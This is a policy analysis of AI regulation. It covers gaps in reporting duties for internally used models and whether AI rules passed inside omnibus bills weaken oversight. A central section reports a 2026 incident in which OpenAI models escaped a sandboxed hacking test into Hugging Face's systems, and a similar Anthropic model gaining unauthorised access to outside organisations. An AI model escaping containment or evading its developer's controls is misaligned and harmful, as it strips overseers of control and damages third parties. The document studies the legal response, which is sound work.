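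The other cause is timing, since product law generally applies once a company sells something, and contract rules apply once a customer buys it. Suppose a developer trains a model more capable than any on the market and keeps it for its own researchers, who use it to help design the next model. The machinery regulation and the product liability directive don't apply, because the model isn't on the market. The Pentagon's contract terms don't apply unless the Pentagon buys the model. Employment law applies only if the company uses the model to manage its own staff. The GDPR may apply, since it covers training as well as use, but only to personal data.

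The dedicated acts treat this developer differently. SB 53 requires its safety plan to cover internal use, and the developer would have to send California regular risk summaries. It would not have to publish a report on the model, because that duty applies only when it makes the model available to others. Whether the EU act applies may depend on what the researchers do with the model. The act's preamble suggests that purely internal use is exempt unless it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. A model that writes the code for the company's chatbot could be essential to that product.

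In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena expect this to become a larger problem. Developers are likely to use their best models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The gap between internal and public models may also grow as AI speeds up the developers' own research.

Engineers find faults by building versions that don't work safely yet, which is a good reason to regulate prototypes less strictly than finished products. But a model under test may be able to reach other organisations' computers, whereas a prototype forklift can hurt only people in the factory.

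### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI identified its own models as the cause.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report this. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, with four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The other covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

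Each part of that category is open to argument:

- The models got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear in July whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
- KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. This goes too far. The test measured hacking ability, and the exclusion applies only to tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour.
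- Arnold and Llerena think the increased risk of catastrophe is the hardest part to show, because the incident injured nobody and caused limited financial loss. That is far below the catastrophe threshold, which is the same as in the Great American AI Act draft. One could reply that the act lists evading a developer's control among the causes of catastrophe, and that the models had just done so.

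OpenAI would have had to decide these questions itself before reporting anything. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because officials need a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous.

If the law had applied, it would have required little. A report under the California law must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The report goes to the Office of Emergency Services and is exempt from public records law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that can face it.

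Hugging Face could have had a clearer duty to report than OpenAI, because the GDPR requires organisations to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the models had taken customers' data.

| Law | Was a report due? | To whom | How fast | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Arguably not | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | $1 million per violation |
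| New York's RAISE Act | No, because it had not started | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Disputed | AI Office | Without undue delay; five days for a serious cyber breach under the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| GDPR | Only from Hugging Face, and only if personal data was at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours | 2% of turnover or €10 million |

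New York's RAISE Act sets a stricter reporting deadline than California's law because the period starts once the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. But both laws define an incident the same way, so the RAISE Act might not have required a report even if it had been in force. It also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which could exclude a model being tested elsewhere.

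OpenAI published far more than any of the state laws would have required. It released a 38-page account on 26 August after working with the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. These disclosures were voluntary, so they give no reliable count of how often such escapes happen, and a company that stays silent avoids the scrutiny OpenAI received.

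### California's response

The incident changed some people's views of SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that it was still strong. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that by September he was calling its failure to cover the incident a mistake. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen the law.

Governor Gavin Newsom responded with an executive order in September, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of a stricter bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024. The resulting recommendations appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November. They would fill several of the gaps in the first table:

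- The state would set baseline safety standards, instead of leaving each company to write its own.
- Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of incident.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

Most of these proposals would need a new law, which the next governor would have to sign because Newsom leaves office in January 2027. California has enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law probably requires frontier developers to hire these assessors or auditors, since the recommendation is to make outside testing mandatory.

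At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act is still a bill, as is the idea of adding rules on containing models to it.

### The Commission's inquiries

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out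 of.

The main legal obstacle is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market". Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers who doubt the Commission's case argue that the act therefore doesn't apply. On this reading, a developer could lose control of an unreleased model without breaching the act.

Arnold and Llerena report that the OpenAI test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exemption is harder to apply to it, although OpenAI could argue that it was testing a version it had never sold.

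The act also gives the Commission an argument because some of its duties begin before a model goes on sale. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the systemic risk threshold, which can happen during training, and the preamble expects developers to evaluate such models before release. A developer that assessed the risks of a test badly may therefore have breached one of these duties. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. The companies can answer that these early duties concern models on their way to market and don't make every laboratory test a regulated activity.

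A weaker reply is that the act's exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". The models did reach the real world, but the act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test inside one.

The duties already applied in July, but the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement, which complicates any fine. The Commission would probably have a stronger case if it could show a failure that continued after that date, such as inadequate containment of later tests.

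The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisation. A spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc reports that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January.

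## Does passing AI rules inside other bills weaken oversight or strengthen it?

Dedicated AI acts reach frontier developers more directly than AI provisions in defence, budget or employment bills. That is a reason to prefer dedicated acts, but several governments that have attempted one since 2022 ended up with a later start date, a narrower law or no law. Whether passing AI rules inside other bills weakens oversight therefore depends on whether the legislature would otherwise pass a dedicated act, and on how late or narrow that act would be.

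### What happened to the dedicated acts

Colorado enacted the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI in May 2024 and never applied it. Legislators couldn't agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated*. That August, Governor Jared Polis called them back to deal with a budget shortfall and added the AI law to the agenda. Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* describes four rival bills, more than 150 lobbyists and a deal that collapsed at the end. The legislature only delayed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

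xAI, the developer of Grok, challenged the act in court. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, as Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports. Senators introduced a replacement four days later. The official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed the bill 13 days after its introduction.

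The replacement is much narrower, but developers must still give their customers documents describing a system's intended uses, known limitations and types of training data. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said of the first, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)).

The replacement is due to start on 1 January 2027, but the state was still taking comments on draft rules in late October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. The attorney general has kept the date and promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May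 that xAI's lawsuit could delay the replacement as well.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to Cooley, an amending regulation took effect only six days before that date and postponed the duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products. Businesses had worried about the original date because they lacked technical standards and guidelines, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

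DLA Piper stresses that the EU did not suspend the act, and the rules for general-purpose models remain. The regulation also added bans and gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But the legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act's demands on high-risk systems are too heavy. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the same demands will return when the delay ends.

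The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also contained two privacy acts. The Speaker of the House of Commons let members vote on the AI act separately at second reading, as Canada's rules on omnibus bills allow, but a single committee then handled the whole bill. The committee stalled in 2024 over a proposed privacy tribunal and never reached the AI clauses. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and no successor to the AI act appears to have become law.

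Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024. It consulted on three ways to enact them: amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework act that would change other laws, or passing a dedicated AI act. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government dropped the guardrails and relied on existing law, with a new AI safety institute to advise regulators.

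The UK government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on developers of the most powerful AI models. Ministers repeatedly delayed it, and no such government bill appears to have reached Parliament by early December 2026. The UK has instead changed its rules on automated decisions through a data act and extended its powers over chatbots through a crime and policing act.

Other governments did pass dedicated acts, and some of these acts are in force.

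| Place | Dedicated act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | AI Act of 2024 | Replaced before it started; narrower law due on 1 January 2027 |
| European Union | AI Act of 2024 | Rules for general-purpose models in force; high-risk duties postponed |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, proposed in 2022 | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Australia | Mandatory guardrails, proposed in 2024 | Dropped in December 2025 |
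| United Kingdom | Bill on the most powerful models, promised in 2024 | Not introduced |
| California | SB 53 of 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act of 2025 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of 2026 | Signed; requires yearly outside audits |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 | In force since 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least the first year |
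| Japan | AI promotion act of 2025 | In force, with no penalties |

The acts that ran into the most trouble would have covered employers, lenders and hospitals as well as AI companies. California's act covers a small number of developers, and Japan's imposes few duties. A broad act with real duties probably creates more opponents than a narrow one, though ten cases can't prove this. The three American acts on frontier developers could still lose much of their force if Congress preempts them.

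Canada's experience doesn't clearly support either side. Its AI act was in substance a dedicated law, but it was part of a larger privacy bill that held it back. Putting an AI rule in another bill helps only if legislators feel bound to pass that bill, and nothing forced Canada's Parliament to pass this one.

### Do the rules pass because they ask for less?

The main argument for putting AI rules inside other bills is that the rules become law. In *Unorthodox Lawmaking, Unorthodox Rulemaking*, Gluck, O'Connell and Po (2015) studied omnibus bills and other departures from the textbook process, and they suggest that perhaps the main social benefit is that policy gets made at all. They note that the political scientist Barbara Sinclair, who coined the term "unorthodox lawmaking", was critical at first but later became more favourable for this reason.

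The best evidence comes from proposals that Congress considered both on their own and inside larger bills. The AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act both began as separate bills but became law only as part of larger ones, so the larger bills clearly helped them pass.

This doesn't show that a demanding rule would have done equally well. Very few of the AI provisions that Congress had enacted by early 2025 set performance requirements, and the Emerging Technology Observatory interprets the record as a sign that Congress is still laying groundwork. More contentious provisions have failed in the same kinds of bill, including the two attempts to preempt state AI laws.

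A demanding rule can become weaker before its bill passes, as one did in Britain. In 2025 the House of Lords voted several times to amend the data bill to make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they trained on. The government opposed this, and the final act instead required ministers to publish reports on copyright and AI.

The case for putting AI rules in the budget is weaker where a legislature can pass strict ones as ordinary bills, as New York's did for chatbots and minors.

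### Less scrutiny, and what it costs

A rule added to a large bill usually gets less public examination. Gluck and colleagues cite Sinclair's finding that Congress bypassed the committee stage for 7% of major measures from the 1960s to the 1980s, an average of 26% between 1993 and 2009, and 45% in 2009–2011. Kraus thinks the AI provisions in the 2026 defence act may have received less news coverage because the act is so long.

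The same lack of attention makes rules easy to remove. In December 2014 a $1.1 trillion spending law undid a requirement on banks from the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. Gluck and colleagues quote a critic who complained that there had been no hearings or chance to debate the change. A clause repealing an AI safety duty could pass the same way.

It is harder to show that less scrutiny produces worse rules. Gluck and colleagues treat this as an open empirical question and note that party leaders sometimes negotiate in more depth than a committee would. Separate bills can also move quickly. Colorado's replacement act went from introduction to the governor's desk in 11 days, although lawmakers had been negotiating changes for two years.

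The EU AI Act is good evidence for the value of a long debate. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and Parliament added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). OpenAI released ChatGPT in that period, so legislators could respond to it before the act was final. That chapter now gives the EU its main power over frontier developers. A yearly defence bill could also have covered the subject, but it would have had to start from whatever the previous year's bill established.

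Gluck and colleagues also warn that when party leaders and their staff draft bills instead of specialist committees, they may overlook other relevant law. Illinois may have made this kind of mistake even without party leaders doing the drafting, as its rule on notice of AI may leave out ordinary job applicants. But employment committees know how hiring works, and defence committees know how to write contract rules. The argument that AI specialists would do better rests mostly on judgement, since nobody appears to have compared their error rates with those of these committees.

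### How agencies carry out omnibus laws

When several committees contribute to a bill, each often wants a role for an agency it oversees, so the resulting law can give several agencies the same job. Gluck and colleagues call this "omnibus implementation" and argue that it is common, while single regulations covering many subjects are still rare.

One example is the 2010 health insurance law, which encouraged groups of hospitals and doctors to coordinate their patients' care. Only the health department had the power to write the rule for these groups, but tax officials and two antitrust agencies also had authority over them, and the agencies at first issued conflicting guidance. The health department had to give the antitrust agencies a role in its regulation. In Dodd-Frank, Congress gave the securities and commodities regulators overlapping powers because two committees each wanted their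 own regulator in charge. This avoided a fight in Congress but left the agencies to resolve the overlap.

When agencies' responsibilities overlap, it is also hard to know which one to blame for a failure. Agencies rarely cooperate formally, and they issued only about 4% of rules jointly in 2010. Unclear wording gives opponents more to use in court, as in *King v. Burwell* (2015), where the Supreme Court criticised the Affordable Care Act's "inartful" drafting but upheld the government's reading of it.

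Sections 1512, 1513, 1533 and 6601 of the 2026 defence act each call for a separate document on AI security, so a company that sells a model to the Pentagon could face four documents on protecting the same model weights. The Pentagon can align the three it controls, but the act doesn't require it to.

Gluck and colleagues rely on examples and other scholars' counts, and don't measure whether agencies carry out omnibus laws worse than other laws. Their two main examples were long laws that each covered one broad subject, one on health insurance and one on finance. A comprehensive AI act could cause the same trouble, since it would involve hospitals, banks, employers and the police. A small rider that names one official may be easier to carry out, though the White House budget office was solely responsible for its AI guidance and still issued it two and a half years late.

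### Different definitions

California's and Colorado's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan compares them in detail, and the differences affect ordinary cases.

| Case | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| A retailer with $500 million in revenue lets software reject job applicants, with no human review | Rules apply | Rules apply |
| The same retailer has a recruiter who understands the score, checks the rest of the file and can overrule it | Rules don't apply | Rules apply if the score affects the outcome more than trivially |
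| A landlord with $3 million in revenue and 900 tenants lets software reject applicants | Rules don't apply | Rules apply |
| A non-profit college lets software reject applicants | Rules don't apply | Rules apply |

California's AI rules don't cover the landlord because the state's privacy law applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue or the personal information of 100,000 people or households. Those thresholds may make sense for a law on the sale of personal data, but being refused a flat harms an applicant just as much when the landlord is small. The agency that wrote the AI rules couldn't remove the thresholds without a change in the law.

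Still, legislatures choose different definitions even in dedicated acts, as the EU's and California's computing thresholds show. The privacy thresholds are clear evidence of a more specific problem with amending an existing law, which is that the AI rule inherits a scope legislators chose for another purpose.

### Expiry and yearly correction

Duties in defence and spending acts often have an end date, as the Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI does. Companies and officials arguably have less reason to prepare for a rule that may lapse. But dedicated bills can have end dates too, as the Great American AI Act draft does.

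A rule with a formal end date can last for many years if Congress keeps renewing it. In 1996 Congress barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos, two years before scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells. It was still renewing the clause when Gluck and colleagues wrote about it in 2015. Supporters of stem-cell research couldn't get the clause out of the yearly spending bill, so Presidents George W. Bush and Obama both used directives to find ways to fund some of the work. An AI clause written for today's models could likewise govern very different ones for decades.

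Supporters reply that a yearly bill gives legislators a regular chance to fix mistakes. The notices on autonomous weapons are the clearest AI example, because each of three defence acts filled a gap in the one before. Basumallik and colleagues also point to a programme that paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar first proposed it as an amendment to the defence act, and later defence acts expanded it. A programme can therefore grow a great deal this way, although this one spent money on willing partners and placed no duties on American companies.

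A yearly bill is still slow for this technology. The assessment framework for the Pentagon's AI is due a year and a half after the 2026 act became law, and developers release new frontier models many times a year. Basumallik and colleagues add that Congress has at other times set deadlines too short for an agency to meet. They recommend regular briefings so that members can spot problems before the next bill.

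### Regulators that already exist

Amending an existing law can save years. Italy's data protection authority was able to stop ChatGPT four months after its release because the GDPR already gave it the power. The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026, more than five years after the Commission proposed the act. This comparison leaves out the more than six years the GDPR took to go from proposal to application. But a legislator who wants a rule enforced next year does better to use a law whose regulator already has staff and procedures.

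A dedicated AI act can also rely on an existing enforcer. Colorado's new law treats violations as deceptive trade practices, so the attorney general can enforce it under the state's consumer protection act. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. New York City assigned its hiring rule to an existing consumer department, and state auditors found the enforcement ineffective. An existing regulator can start enforcing sooner, but it has other work, and its staff may know little about AI.

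### Do small rules reduce the pressure for a larger one?

Some critics fear that passing a few modest AI provisions lets legislators claim they have dealt with the subject. Congress has enacted well over a hundred such provisions and no general AI act. That record is consistent with the critics' fear, but it is equally consistent with Congress passing few controversial laws on any subject.

Some governments have given existing rules as a reason not to legislate. Australia's plan dropped the guardrails and relied on existing law. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict bill on frontier models in 2024, his office pointed to 17 other AI bills he had signed in the previous month. Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, so if the earlier bills reduced pressure for a frontier law, they did not do so for long. New York passed the RAISE Act seven months after its budget rule on AI companions, and Illinois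 passed its frontier act two years after adding AI to its Human Rights Act. Experience with a small rule may have made a larger one easier to pass in these states, or voters may have become more worried about AI.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when the fear that riders weaken oversight matters. Suppose there are ten frontier developers. A dedicated act would cover all ten but might not pass, while a defence rider would certainly pass but cover only the four with Pentagon contracts.

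- If the act has a 5% chance, it covers half a developer on average. Adding the rider guarantees four, even if it destroys the act's chances.
- If the act has a 60% chance, it covers six on average. Adding the rider raises the average unless it cuts the act's chance to below a third.

The calculation counts only how many developers a law covers. A dedicated act would probably also impose stricter requirements on each developer, which makes it somewhat easier for the rider to do harm. No study appears to have measured how much an AI rider changes the chance of a full act, so the size of the effect is a matter of judgement. It is likely to be small in a Congress where the FRONTIER Act has not left committee. It could be larger in California, where the outgoing governor supports the proposals to strengthen SB 53 but the next governor might be satisfied with a narrower amendment in a budget bill.
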